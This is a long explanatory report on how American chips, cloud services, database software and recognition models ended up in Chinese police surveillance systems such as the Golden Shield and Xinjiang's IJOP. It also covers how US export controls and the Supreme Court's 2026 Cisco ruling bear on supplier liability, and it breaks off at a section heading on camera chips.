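# How general-purpose AI chips, cloud services and models end up in authoritarian state surveillance, and what can control it

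## What is a state surveillance system built from, and what counts as leakage?

State surveillance is the collection of information about people by a government to watch, predict or control what they do. Police now combine camera images, phone records, payments and travel bookings, and use software to pick out people to question, stop or detain. Much of the equipment is ordinary. A police camera network runs on the same kinds of processors, hard drives and database programs that a hospital or an online shop would buy, and its face-matching software works much like the feature that sorts a phone's photographs by person. A general-purpose component is a chip, cloud service, software product or AI model made for many uses, including surveillance.

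China has the largest state surveillance system in the world. Analysts estimate that it has more surveillance cameras than all other countries combined, about one for every two people, according to *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025). This Associated Press investigation drew on leaked emails, classified blueprints, procurement records and more than 100 interviews. American firms sold by far the most technology for the system, though German, Japanese and Korean firms also sold some.

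### The layers of a police system

In July 2021 the police of Henan, a Chinese province of 99 million people, published a tender of nearly 200 pages for a system to track journalists, international students and other "suspicious people". Reuters' *Chinese province targets journalists, foreign students with planned new surveillance system* (2021) describes the tender. The software company Neusoft won the contract that September for 5 million yuan, about $782,000. Reuters could not establish whether the system was operating, so the tender is better evidence of what the police wanted than of what they have. It is unusually detailed, enough to show how the system would track a reporter who buys a train ticket to Henan and walks out of the station.

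The reporter leaves two traces, a train booking and an image of their face. Both come from the system's bottom layer, its sensors, which include anything that produces a record, such as cameras, phone masts, hotel check-in desks and card terminals. A railway's booking system is built to sell seats, and it serves the police only when someone orders the railway to pass on its records. The cameras are more specialised, though their lenses and image sensors are stock parts. Henan's police wanted 3,000 cameras with facial recognition that could build a file on a person even if a mask or glasses partly covered their face.

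A small chip inside the camera can find the face in the picture and cut it out, and a larger one in a server compares it with stored faces. The server chips are often graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. Nothing in a GPU is specific to police work, and the same chip can render a film or screen drug molecules. Kang found Nvidia and Intel chips processing data in the police systems that track the Yangs, a farming family in Jiangsu province who have protested since 2009 against the seizure of their land.

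The booking and the face image are then stored in separate database tables, which a program can link using the reporter's identity number to retrieve the ticket, hotel stay and photograph together. In the Yangs' case, maintenance contracts from 2025 show that the servers, switches and drives came from IBM, Dell, HP, Cisco and Seagate, and that the database ran on software from Oracle and VMware. A police force can also rent this layer. Huawei's cloud services supported Neusoft's winning bid in Henan, according to Biometric Update's *Chinese province to use facial recognition to track foreign journalists and others*. All of these products and services are general-purpose, and only the data and the choice of which columns to keep are specific to the police.

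Recognition models turn the stored picture into a name. Such a model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Engineers set the weights by training the network. They run example photographs through it, measure how wrong the output is, adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this millions of times. A face-recognition network turns each photograph into a list of a few hundred numbers, and training moves lists for the same person closer together and lists for different people farther apart. Using the trained network on new data is called inference. The network turns the reporter's face into a list of numbers, and the software looks for stored lists within a chosen distance of it.

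That distance is a setting, and it affects how many people the software wrongly matches. The expected number of wrong matches in a search is the size of the database multiplied by the rate at which the software confuses two strangers. At a rate of one in a million, searching a database of Henan's 99 million inhabitants would return about 99 wrong people. A tighter setting reduces false matches but misses more correct ones. A former Xinjiang police officer who checked identity cards against the cameras' results told Kang that misidentifications were frequent.

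Language models, which produce and classify text, belong to the same layer. They can summarise a suspect's messages or sort complaints by topic, and a city's parking department might use an identical model on its own mail. For large models, training and inference differ mainly in how much computing power they need. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working for weeks or months, whereas many finished models run on a single server. Anyone who has a model's weights can skip the training, or add a short round of it on their own records. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights and run them on their own machines.

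The fusion platform sits above all this and is the layer most clearly built for policing. This software joins police, telecom, travel, camera and other records into one file per person and raises alerts. Henan's police planned to sort journalists into red, yellow and green, in decreasing order of risk, and to issue a warning whenever one of them checked into a hotel, bought a ticket or crossed the provincial border. The reporter would have set off an alert when buying the ticket, before any camera was involved. Human Rights Watch found that the best-known platform of this kind, in Xinjiang in China's far west, aggregates data about people and flags some of them to officials.

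A surveillance system also needs people to act on what it finds. At least 2,000 officials and police officers were to operate the Henan system, which was connected to forces across the province, and suspicious persons "must be tailed and controlled", according to its instructions. The Yangs have repeatedly faced this kind of enforcement. They tried to travel to Beijing about 20 times in a few years, and masked men seized them, often before they had set out. According to charges the father received in 2025, police spent about $37,000 on stopping the family's petitions.

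### Which states count as authoritarian

In political science, an authoritarian state usually means one whose rulers do not have to win free and fair elections. One way to draw the line is with the V-Dem Institute's Regimes of the World index, which sorts countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies. The first two groups are authoritarian, and China is a closed autocracy. The index is limited for studying surveillance because it relies on the judgement of country experts, divides a continuous scale at fixed points, and gives a whole country one label however its individual police forces behave. It also grades how rulers gain and hold power, not how much they watch people.

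Democracies build similar systems from similar parts. US agencies use AI to help track and detain migrants, Kang noted, and the Xinjiang government, asked about its own record, called the United States "a true surveillance state". *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Joshi and Feldstein, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, reported that the average country score on a separate measure, digital repression, rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. Scores rose in China and Russia, and also in the United States, Argentina and Italy. One reason the paper gave is that inference has become cheap enough for governments with modest means.

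The two differ mostly in what a person can do after the alert goes out. In June 2015 a judge ruled that officials had taken the Yangs' land illegally. A few weeks later, police across China detained hundreds of human rights lawyers, whom they had identified using the Golden Shield, the national policing system, and officials told the Yangs that the judgment was being overturned. In a country with working courts, a camera network may use the same hardware, but the people it targets may still have a legal remedy.

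### Leakage and its routes

Leakage occurs when a general-purpose component ends up in a repressive state system, whether or not the supplier knew. The term does not imply that the supplier did anything wrong.

Direct sale is the simplest route. As late as 2022, Dell and its then subsidiary VMware sold cloud software and storage devices to police in Tibet and Xinjiang, and to bodies that supplied those police with data. In a resale, an intermediary sells the maker's product to the user. IBM licensed a Shanghai company, Landasoft, to sell Chinese police i2, IBM's software for analysing connections between people. Joint development transfers know-how as well as goods. Nvidia and Intel worked with China's three largest surveillance companies to add AI to their cameras, until US sanctions ended the arrangement.

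A customer who rents computing power runs software on a provider's servers over a network, so the hardware stays where it is. This is called infrastructure as a service when it covers servers, storage and networks. Landasoft opened accounts with Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure in 2018, hoping to sell cloud products to police clients. Amazon told Kang that Landasoft had used its services very little and only briefly, and not for the software behind the Xinjiang crackdown. The US government now treats the remote use of chips as a serious gap in its export controls. When the Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes and enforces those controls, announced new rules in November 2026, it pointed to data centres in third countries as a way around limits on physical shipment (BIS, 2026).

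Copying and downloading need no transaction with the supplier. Landasoft sold i2 for years before releasing its own platform, which one of its project managers wrote in a leaked email "is developed based on i2". Downloading, unlike this kind of copying, is lawful and intended. A developer who posts model weights publicly lets anyone take them, including police forces, and may never learn who did.

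Landasoft was thus a reseller, a copier and a cloud customer within a few years, which suggests that closing one route alone may achieve little. The routes also differ in whether a supplier can refuse a customer. A seller, cloud provider or development partner deals with the customer directly and can turn it away. The maker of a resold product can refuse only through its distributor, and the maker of a copied or downloaded product cannot refuse at all.

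### What the supplier knew

A supplier that is able to refuse a customer is unlikely to do so unless it knows of a reason to. Some suppliers plainly don't know how their products are used, such as a chip maker whose part passes through two distributors into an unbranded camera. Others could have found out. Microsoft said that Landasoft had reached Azure through a self-service portal, since retired, which may well mean that no employee ever considered the account. But Landasoft had sold police software for years and exhibited it at a trade fair in Xinjiang in 2015, and a modest background check would probably have found this.

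A few suppliers advertised their products for police surveillance. In 2022 Seagate wrote on the Chinese platform WeChat that it sold hard drives "tailor made" for AI video systems that police could use to "control key persons" ("key persons" is the official term for people on a blacklist). In 2019 Dell and a Chinese surveillance firm promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition", also on WeChat. Such companies cannot say they were unaware of what their customers did. They may still have broken no law, and those that answered Kang said they complied with export rules or with the law generally. Whether a sale to a police force is illegal depends on what the export rules cover.

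### How export control works

Under the US Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, most goods can be exported without a licence. An exporter needs one only if a rule requires it for the particular item, destination, recipient or use.

The oldest method is to list controlled items. Each item has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), such as 3A090 for advanced computing chips, which exporters use together with the destination to determine whether they must apply for a licence. Lists suit specialised goods. After the Tiananmen killings of 1989, the United States barred exports of military and policing gear to China, but sanctions experts told Kang that the ban took no account of newer technologies or of general-use products that police can also use. Database servers were never on that list. Advanced AI chips are now listed, and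 since November 2026 exporters have needed a licence to send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, among other countries, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on.

End-user rules depend on who receives the item. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that may not receive controlled American goods without a licence. It also applies a broader test to advanced chips. Under its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. An exporter therefore needs a licence to supply these chips to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Dubai.

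End-use rules depend on how an item will be used. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, is a recent example. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". An exporter must now obtain a licence for advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in those same countries. The regulations define an "item" as a commodity, software or technology. A rented hour of computing doesn't fit easily into any of these categories, which may be why the new control applies to the chip and not to the rental.

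"Knowledge" has a wider meaning here than in everyday speech. BIS's definition, as it stood in August 2026, includes awareness of a high probability that something is so, and officials may infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids them. Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, an exporter who meets a red flag, such as a buyer reluctant to discuss what a product is for, must inquire, and a firm must not "self-blind" by telling its sales staff to avoid the subject. If there is no red flag and no express requirement elsewhere, the version of the guidance current at the start of 2026 lets the exporter take the customer's word. The knowledge must also concern something the rules restrict, so a company that knows its customer is a police force commits no offence if no rule covers the sale.

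Where a rule applies, the exporter asks BIS for a licence unless a licence exception, a standing permission with conditions, covers the case. Officials nearly always refuse applications under a presumption of denial, but may approve them under case-by-case review. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. This made sales possible while keeping the chips on the control list.

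As of August 2026, *§ 734.7 Published*, in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, exempted unclassified technology or software from the export rules once its owner had made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it further. Posting it on an open website was enough. The exemption did not cover some encryption software or the computer files for making guns, and the section did not mention AI models.

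BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) briefly added model weights to the export control list, under ECCN 4E091, but only for certain advanced models whose developers kept the weights closed. BIS never enforced the framework, and the November 2026 rule removed the entry, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) noted. A Chinese police department may therefore need a US licence to buy an advanced American chip, but it can download for free the open weights it would run on that chip.

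## What did partnerships with American vendors give Chinese police?

Besides selling software to the Chinese police, several American companies helped design systems, licensed local firms to sell their products, and sometimes worked alongside police researchers. Kang concluded from the Associated Press (AP) investigation of September 2025 that American firms "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state. The evidence for this is much stronger for some companies than for others.

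### What the investigation rests on

The AP's investigation took three years, Kang recounted in *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role* (2025). It began when Yael Grauer, a freelance journalist, obtained more than 20,000 internal emails and a large database from Landasoft, the Shanghai firm that resold IBM's i2 software. A whistleblower had meanwhile taken thousands of pages of classified blueprints and accounting ledgers out of China. The documents came from a military contractor that had worked with IBM. ChinaFile, a magazine of the non-profit Asia Society, supplied over 4,000 procurement bids, and reporters gathered hundreds of brochures, posts and presentations, many of them marked "internal".

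The whistleblower, the intermediaries and most of the Chinese officials and engineers who gave interviews are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check every part of the reporting. The reporters checked the Landasoft emails by searching for the phone numbers in them and comparing the emails' contents with public records. Chinese corporate filings separately confirmed that Landasoft had resold i2. Three outside specialists judged the classified papers authentic. One of them, Conor Healy of the surveillance research publication IPVM, called it "effectively inconceivable" that they were not.

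These documents prove different kinds of things. A blueprint shows what a contractor meant to build and with whom, and a ledger shows what somebody paid for. A brochure shows only what a company wanted police to think of its product, and salespeople exaggerate. Emails between Landasoft staff are probably the best evidence in the collection, because the writers had no outside reader to impress. The account of i2 draws on several of these kinds of document, while the account of IBM's design work for the national police system rests mainly on its Chinese partner's papers.

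### IBM, Huadi and the Golden Shield

Beijing began planning the Golden Shield, its programme to digitise the police, soon after the Tiananmen protests of 1989. It became a larger market for foreign companies after the September 2001 attacks. By then, American firms were selling their own government billions of dollars' worth of surveillance technology, promising that connected records could expose a plot in advance. They made the same case in China. A former Xinjiang police official told Kang that "these concepts all came from the West." IBM, Cisco and Oracle won Golden Shield orders.

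In 2009 IBM worked on the programme's second phase with Huadi, a state-owned subsidiary of China's biggest missile contractor. The blueprints describe predictive policing, which means searching records for people who may cause trouble before they have done anything. One Huadi blueprint included the words "Consolidate Communist Party rule" and described databases that would track hundreds of thousands of people online. According to the Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation*, the two companies also designed national intelligence systems, including a counterterrorism system that the Chinese military and the Ministry of State Security, the secret police, later used. They also built the national fingerprint database.

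The police map system shows how such a design is used to control people. In 2009 IBM, Oracle and the Californian mapping company Esri sold hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of software for it, and in 2013 HP said it had sold Chinese police "digital fencing". To set up a digital fence, an officer marks an area on a map and links it to a person's file. The software then sends an alert whenever a new record, such as a phone signal or a train ticket, places that person outside the area. Chinese police still receive such alerts when Uyghurs, Tibetans or dissidents leave their province, county or even village. In 2020 the US government placed only narrow restrictions on exports of such mapping software to China. Esri denied involvement but did not respond to the examples that reporters sent it.

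IBM described any dealings it may have had with Chinese government agencies as "old, stale interactions". It said that it knew of no present abuse, and that any misuse was outside its control and not something it had contemplated at the time. It also said that it had never sold fingerprinting products to the government in violation of US law, and that it suspended business with Huadi in 2019. The line about Party rule comes from Huadi's paper, and does not by itself prove that anyone at IBM read it. But IBM's sales material from the same year makes it hard to believe that the company never thought about political policing. In August 2009, a month after deadly riots in Xinjiang, IBM produced a pamphlet for Chinese officials that cited the riots and offered technology to "ensure urban safety and stability".

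### How i2 became a Chinese product

The Xinjiang government drew a similar lesson from the riots. Three engineers who worked for it at the time told Kang that officials blamed the police for failing to identify the people they regarded as separatists and extremists. Xinjiang's police and data systems already ran on IBM, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft products, but the databases were not connected. Officials therefore ordered a central database, which was the beginning of Xinjiang's fusion platform. It was to draw on data from banks, railways and phone companies, and to hold complete information on everyone they considered suspicious and on their relatives going back three generations.

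IBM opened an "Institute for Electronic Governance Innovation" in Beijing in December 2009, and in 2011 it bought i2, whose software does link analysis. The software represents each person, phone, address or bank account as a point and draws a line between any two that a record connects, such as a call or a payment. Starting from one suspect, an investigator can follow the lines and find, for instance, that four strangers have all used the same phone. Detectives use the method to investigate fraud and drug gangs, but it works equally well for mapping the members of a prayer group. IBM promoted i2's ability to analyse Chinese social media and licensed Landasoft to sell it to China's police.

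Landasoft sold i2 to customers including the Xinjiang police. Its emails and records show that it copied the program for its own platform, including a proprietary system for displaying data, and adapted the result for Chinese customers. In April 2015 Nureli Abliz, one of the three engineers, saw the company's booth at a closed-door exhibition in Xinjiang, where it was advertising software that could supposedly get extremists detained before they caused trouble. Landasoft signed contracts with the Xinjiang police that autumn, and its software later powered the region's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP.

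IBM said that it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, barred sales to the Tibetan and Xinjiang police in 2015, and has no record of selling i2 to Xinjiang's Public Security Bureau. But according to the Associated Press, leaked emails show IBM's agents selling i2 to the Xinjiang police throughout the 2010s. Both accounts could be true, because IBM's records may show only what its reseller bought, not where the copies went. IBM kept promoting i2 elsewhere in China. It held a conference on i2 in Beijing in 2018, and a presentation that seems to date from the same year listed the internet police of Shanghai and Guangzhou as users.

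If IBM's date is right, it dropped Landasoft about a year before the Xinjiang contracts. The break came too late to make much difference, because Landasoft already had its own product and police customers who knew it.

### How the IJOP picked people out

Kang worked out how the platform operated from a leaked copy of Landasoft's program, internal papers and the accounts of 16 people who had served in Xinjiang as police officers, officials or engineers. The authorities had to collect data on almost everyone before the software could sort people. Workers put up millions of cameras and wired more than 7,000 police outposts, often a few hundred metres apart. The government recruited nearly 100,000 officers, who went door to door taking names, addresses, fingerprints and face scans.

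From late 2016 the software combined the contents of the central police database into a file on each person and attached tags that included "went on pilgrimage", "studied abroad", "overseas phone", "goes out at night" and "unemployed", none of which describes a crime. Administrators questioned the people who had tags and gave them a risk score, often out of 100, deducting points for things like growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur. They then recorded each person as high, medium or low risk. A thirty-year-old Uyghur assessed on that scale would have lost points for both age and ethnicity, regardless of anything they had done.

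The software also produced lists of people for police to act on immediately. Kalbinur Sidik, a teacher whom officials had assigned to collect information on the residents of her building, watched a young official click a button labelled "Push Alert". The screen filled with names, and the official explained that these people would be detained and interrogated over suspected ties to terrorism. In a single week of 2017, the IJOP flagged 24,412 people as "suspicious", and police detained most of them. That is about 3,500 people a day, but if the week's names were divided evenly among the 7,000 outposts, each would receive only three or four, which a local police post could easily manage.

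Officers were often afraid to question the results. Abliz recalled their superiors telling them that "computers cannot lie", but Landasoft's engineers knew the software made mistakes. In one set of emails, they were hurrying to fix a bug so that police could release hundreds of people whom the software had classed as high-risk. In February 2018 the IJOP flagged Parida Qabylqai, a pharmacist at a military hospital, because she had visited her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss assumed there had been a mistake until he looked her up and found her name on the list. She was soon in a camp, where the staff told her they did not have to explain anything because the IJOP had listed her.

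Sidik and five other former officers and administrators said that Xinjiang officials issued arrest quotas. Police would have had to fill those quotas even without the software, so it did not set the scale of the detentions, which eventually put around a million people in camps and prisons. The IJOP quickly gave police names, with a reason for each that nobody dared to dispute. Xinjiang's government said that it uses surveillance to fight terrorism and crime and targets no particular ethnicity, which is hard to reconcile with a score that went down for being Uyghur. Kang's evidence links the platform's underlying software and display system to i2, but does not link the tags or scoring rules to IBM.

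### What a partnership passes on

The most lasting thing a partner can supply is a working design, because a police force can keep using it with equipment from any vendor. Police can buy servers and databases, but they still have to know which records to collect and how to join them. Valentin Weber, who studied Chinese police use of American technology at the German Council on Foreign Relations, told Kang that China's capability had been "close to zero". That may be too sweeping, but it fits the blueprints, in which IBM appears as a co-designer of systems as well as a supplier of parts.

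There is less evidence that vendors trained Chinese police. The Associated Press found that staff from Nvidia, IBM and the Japanese company Hitachi collaborated with Chinese police researchers and companies on surveillance technology. In 2021 researchers from IBM and the US Army co-wrote a paper on AI video analysis with a Chinese police researcher who worked at a company under sanctions. The Army said that he worked on the paper only after its own researcher had finished. Colleagues share knowledge in this way, but that is very different from teaching police officers how to run a system.

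Joint work also lets a company test its product in real police work. In 2019, Intel said in marketing material that it had improved a fingerprint reader with Hisign, a Chinese company that sold to the Xinjiang police, and that a municipal police bureau had tried the device in actual use. Intel and Nvidia worked in a similar way with China's largest camera makers. Partners can ask for changes to a product, unlike customers who buy a finished chip. Intel said that it has had no technical engagement with Hisign since 2024 and would "act swiftly" on any credible report of misuse.

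The sales licence gave IBM access to police departments that a foreign company would have struggled to reach, and it gave Landasoft a well-known product to sell them. But a reseller also learns how the product works, what customers complain about and how much they will pay, which helps if it later decides to compete. Landasoft was better placed than an ordinary buyer to copy i2 because it had been selling the original to the same police.

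Maintenance contracts for IBM, Dell, HP, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft products are still ubiquitous in Chinese policing, and third parties often hold them. The Xinjiang engineers told Kang that the government preferred Chinese hardware but found foreign software irreplaceable, partly because it performed better and partly because it worked with the American-built systems the police already had. Early sales thus created demand for later ones, and the Xinjiang systems included Oracle, Microsoft and VMware software.

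A vendor can stop sending updates and spare parts, but it cannot take back a design or a copied program. This helps explain why the sanctions and public anger of 2019 had a limited effect. The flow of American technology slowed considerably, but Chinese companies kept building on what was already there and replaced some of it.

In reply to the investigation, Dell said it carries out "rigorous due diligence" on export controls, and Microsoft said it had found no evidence that it knowingly sold to the military or police for Golden Shield updates. Landasoft, Huadi, HP and Motorola did not respond. Four practising lawyers told Kang that sales like these might have violated at least the spirit of American export law at the time, which the companies denied. Raj Bhala, who teaches trade law at the University of Kansas, called it a grey area and said he would need more facts. The American government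 may share the blame, because a later AP investigation found that it had allowed and even helped American firms to sell surveillance technology to China, according to a summary by FIPA, a Canadian privacy group.

### The Falun Gong case against Cisco

Cisco, a Californian maker of networking equipment, was a supplier to the Golden Shield, which helped police find Falun Gong practitioners. In 2011 a group of practitioners sued the company and two of its executives in a federal court in California. Falun Gong is a spiritual movement that emerged in China in the 1990s. The Communist Party outlawed its organisations in 1999 and has since imprisoned and tortured many followers.

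No court tested the plaintiffs' account in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* at trial. Judges had to assume it was true while they decided whether the law allowed such a suit, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor summarised it on that basis in her dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's 2026 decision. According to the complaint, the Party wanted a nationwide system to track Falun Gong activity online, which Chinese engineers did not know how to build, and Cisco campaigned for the work. Its brochures at Chinese trade shows allegedly described its services as useful for the *douzheng*, or violent struggle, against Falun Gong. The Party chose Cisco to submit designs in 2001 and later awarded it contracts. Cisco's engineers, working from the United States, then allegedly built a system that analysed patterns of internet use to identify individual practitioners, and they continued to support and expand it from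 San Jose.

The plaintiffs, thirteen Chinese nationals and one US citizen, said the police had used the results during torture. Scheffer (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, quoted their accounts from an earlier brief. While officers poured ice water over one man, they brought up his emails and a Falun Gong website he had created anonymously. Officers questioned another about his wife's whereabouts and about messages she had sent to other believers.

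Some evidence from outside the lawsuit supports its allegations, which Cisco disputes. Kang reviewed a 2008 Cisco presentation that said the company's products could identify over 90% of Falun Gong material on the web. Documents leaked to the press that year showed that Cisco saw the Golden Shield as a sales opportunity. The complaint presents the phrase "evil cult" in those documents as Cisco's own language about Falun Gong, but by Kang's account Cisco was quoting a Chinese official. If so, the phrase is good evidence that Cisco knew what its customer wanted, but weaker evidence that Cisco wanted it too.

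### What the Supreme Court decided

The plaintiffs relied on two laws. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners bring civil suits in federal court over wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations". The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 lets victims claim damages from an individual who "subjects" them to torture. Cisco had not tortured anyone itself, so under both laws the plaintiffs had to argue that it had aided and abetted (knowingly helped) those who did. A district court dismissed the suit in 2014. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the aiding-and-abetting claims proceed under both laws, and Cisco appealed.

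On 23 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for Cisco on the Alien Tort Statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion rests on the difference between jurisdiction, which is a court's power to hear a type of case, and a cause of action, which is a person's right to sue over a particular wrong. The statute grants only jurisdiction, but in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) the Court had left judges some room to create new causes of action under it. A plaintiff had to show that the conduct broke a clearly defined and widely accepted international rule, and that it would be prudent for a court to act when Congress had not.

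Barrett concluded that no plaintiff can now satisfy the requirement of prudence. Under the Court's more recent cases, judges cannot create a remedy if there is a single good reason to think that Congress might not want it. There is always such a reason in suits like this, because they require an American court to judge a foreign state's conduct, and foreign policy belongs to Congress and the president. Barrett added that Congress had already provided its own remedy in the torture statute. The cases in which a court could safely create a new right to sue were therefore "a null set", and if there is no right to sue over a violation, there can be none to sue over helping with it. The Court left alone three claims familiar to lawyers in 1789, for piracy, attacks on the rights of ambassadors and violations of safe conduct.

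The justices found the torture statute an easier question. It does not mention aiding and abetting, and the majority held that to "subject" someone to torture means to cause it, not merely to help. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Elena Kagan, who dissented on the older law, agreed with this result but not with all of the reasoning. White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* pointed out that only Sotomayor dissented on both. She argued that an informant who passes on sensitive information so that a torturer can exploit the victim's weaknesses has, in ordinary English, subjected the victim to torture. The plaintiffs' account of the Golden Shield is close to that example.

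Sotomayor accused the majority of overruling *Sosa*, the Court's precedent on the Alien Tort Statute, without admitting it. She argued that judges should weigh the risk to foreign policy case by case, and that the risk here was small. Congress and successive administrations had condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong for years. China was not a defendant and had not objected to the suit, as it had to an earlier one against Chinese officials. She also saw no flood of litigation. By 2022, plaintiffs had filed only about 300 suits under the statute in its entire history, and 52 had succeeded.

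The majority answered part of this by noting that many more plaintiffs had obtained settlements than had won in court, some for millions of dollars, so a count of judgments understates what the law cost defendants. It also pointed to the appeals judge who dissented in 2023, reasoning that a verdict against Cisco would require finding that China's Communist Party and its Ministry of Public Security broke international law. Such a finding would do real but modest diplomatic harm, since the US government has already imposed sanctions on Chinese officials over abuses of this kind. The majority's better argument is that even if Sotomayor is right about the diplomacy of this case, it does not follow that judges should be the ones to create the right to sue.

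The justices did not decide whether Cisco had done what the plaintiffs alleged, or how much a supplier must know before it is liable. Under the majority's reasoning, a company that built a tracking system to order, knowing how the police meant to use it, would win on the same grounds as one that sold them cables without knowing what they were for.

### Cisco's defence of off-the-shelf goods

Cisco told Kang that the allegations could "open the floodgates" to suits over lawful exports of "off-the-shelf goods and services". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief supporting Cisco, also described the company as a lawful seller of networking hardware and software. This argument is serious because it applies to almost every general-purpose component. A router forwards data the same way for a hospital as for a police ministry, and a filter that blocks gambling sites in an office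 will block Falun Gong pages if someone gives it a different list. If sellers were liable whenever a government misused such equipment, they could avoid the risk only by leaving the country, and hospitals would lose their supplier too.

A company also needs to know the rules before it sells. Cisco could check whether export controls required a licence for an item, but it could not know how a jury would judge, many years later, a sale that no rule had forbidden. Lawsuits are expensive even for defendants who win, and this one ran for fifteen years without reaching a trial.

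The law on aiding and abetting already gives ordinary sellers some protection. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), which Sotomayor cited, the Supreme Court held that a defendant must have "consciously and culpably" taken part in a wrong so as to help it succeed. Selling standard routers to a telephone company does not meet that test. The complaint against Cisco describes a custom product, with features that engineers designed to pick out members of one religious group. Cisco and the plaintiffs disagree sharply about what it sold, and a trial could have settled the question.

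IBM's dealings are harder to classify. Its work with Huadi, if the blueprints are accurate, looks like custom design for a security service. i2 was a standard product, though it was made for investigators and sold to police through an agent. It would be difficult to treat IBM as an accomplice in what Landasoft did with a copied program after the two companies had stopped working together. IBM might still have been careless in choosing and supervising its reseller, but that is much less serious than knowingly taking part.

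### What remains open

Former US war crimes ambassador David Scheffer, who had joined a brief for the plaintiffs, wrote that the ruling "effectively cleared the way" for American companies to enable repressive governments. That goes further than the decision, which did not affect export controls or sanctions and still allows some kinds of lawsuit. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts, where the plaintiffs have argued that their state-law claims survive, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II*. State law covers ordinary civil wrongs and does not depend on the law of nations. *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (Livshiz, Harkness and colleagues, 2026) lists foreign law and other federal statutes as other possible grounds for suing. One such statute, on trafficking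 and forced labour, expressly covers aiding and abetting, but it would not help someone whose complaint is about surveillance and torture.

Cope (2026) concluded in November, in *U.S. Supreme Court Deals Final Blow to Corporate Human Rights Accountability*, that after the Court's ruling nobody can use the Alien Tort Statute to hold technology companies liable for aiding abuses unless Congress passes new legislation. Cope was writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had supported the plaintiffs. The Court's majority did not dispute that Congress has the power to act, since the Constitution expressly lets it define and punish offences against the law of nations.

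Senators Dick Durbin and Sherrod Brown earlier introduced an Alien Tort Statute Clarification Act, which would have stated that the statute applies to conduct outside the United States, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Durbin, Brown Introduce Legislation To Clarify Critical Tool*. That would have addressed a limit the Supreme Court imposed in 2013, but it would no longer be enough, because a law about where the statute applies does not give anyone a right to sue. A new act would have to create that right and allow suits against those who help commit abuses. It would also have to say how much a supplier must have known or intended, so that a company that designs a system to hunt down believers is liable and one that sells an ordinary router is not.

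## How did foreign chips reach police camera networks, and what did export bans change?

Chips are harder to trace to a police force than the tracking system that Cisco allegedly designed, because they usually pass through a camera maker, a server company or a distributor, and most would work equally well in an office computer. Export bans have mostly targeted police equipment, particular companies or very powerful processors, but a camera network can do much of its work without such processors.

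### From the video stream to the alert

A high-definition camera records about two million pixels per picture and 25 pictures a second. At three bytes per pixel, that is roughly 155 megabytes a second, too much to send across a city from thousands of cameras. A chip in the camera therefore compresses the video. It sends a complete picture only occasionally and describes what has changed in between, which can make the stream a few hundred times smaller. Recognition software needs whole pictures, so a chip at the receiving end has to decode the stream first.

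A small neural network then finds the faces. The software rotates and scales each one to a standard position so that the recognition model can convert it into a list of numbers for comparison with a watchlist.

Comparing faces takes little computing. If each face is represented by a list of 512 numbers, a common length, comparing two faces takes about a thousand multiplications and additions. Checking one passer-by against 10,000 wanted people therefore takes about ten million, which an ordinary laptop can do in less than a hundredth of a second. Decoding the video and looking for faces take far more computing, because the system has to do both for every camera all day. But each camera's video can be processed separately, so a police force that cannot buy one fast chip can divide its cameras among several slower ones. The main drawback is higher spending on electricity and floor space.

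Training a recognition model on weaker chips is harder than running one on them, because chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging results, and slow ones hold up the rest. Police forces rarely train models themselves. They buy finished ones from specialist companies, which need strong chips to develop them. Cutting off those chips may delay or weaken the next version, but police can keep using the version they already have.

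A camera that detects faces itself saves network capacity because it sends only small cropped images. But a camera chip runs on a few watts, so it can handle only a small model, and it has no access to other cameras' past footage, so searching old footage and following one person across a city are done in a data centre. Devices such as video recorders and door terminals fall in between, storing footage or checking faces for a single building. Manufacturers have a better chance of tracing data-centre chips, which can cost thousands of dollars each and have fewer buyers, than camera chips, which are cheap and sell in huge numbers through distributors.

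### Nvidia, Intel and the Chinese camera makers

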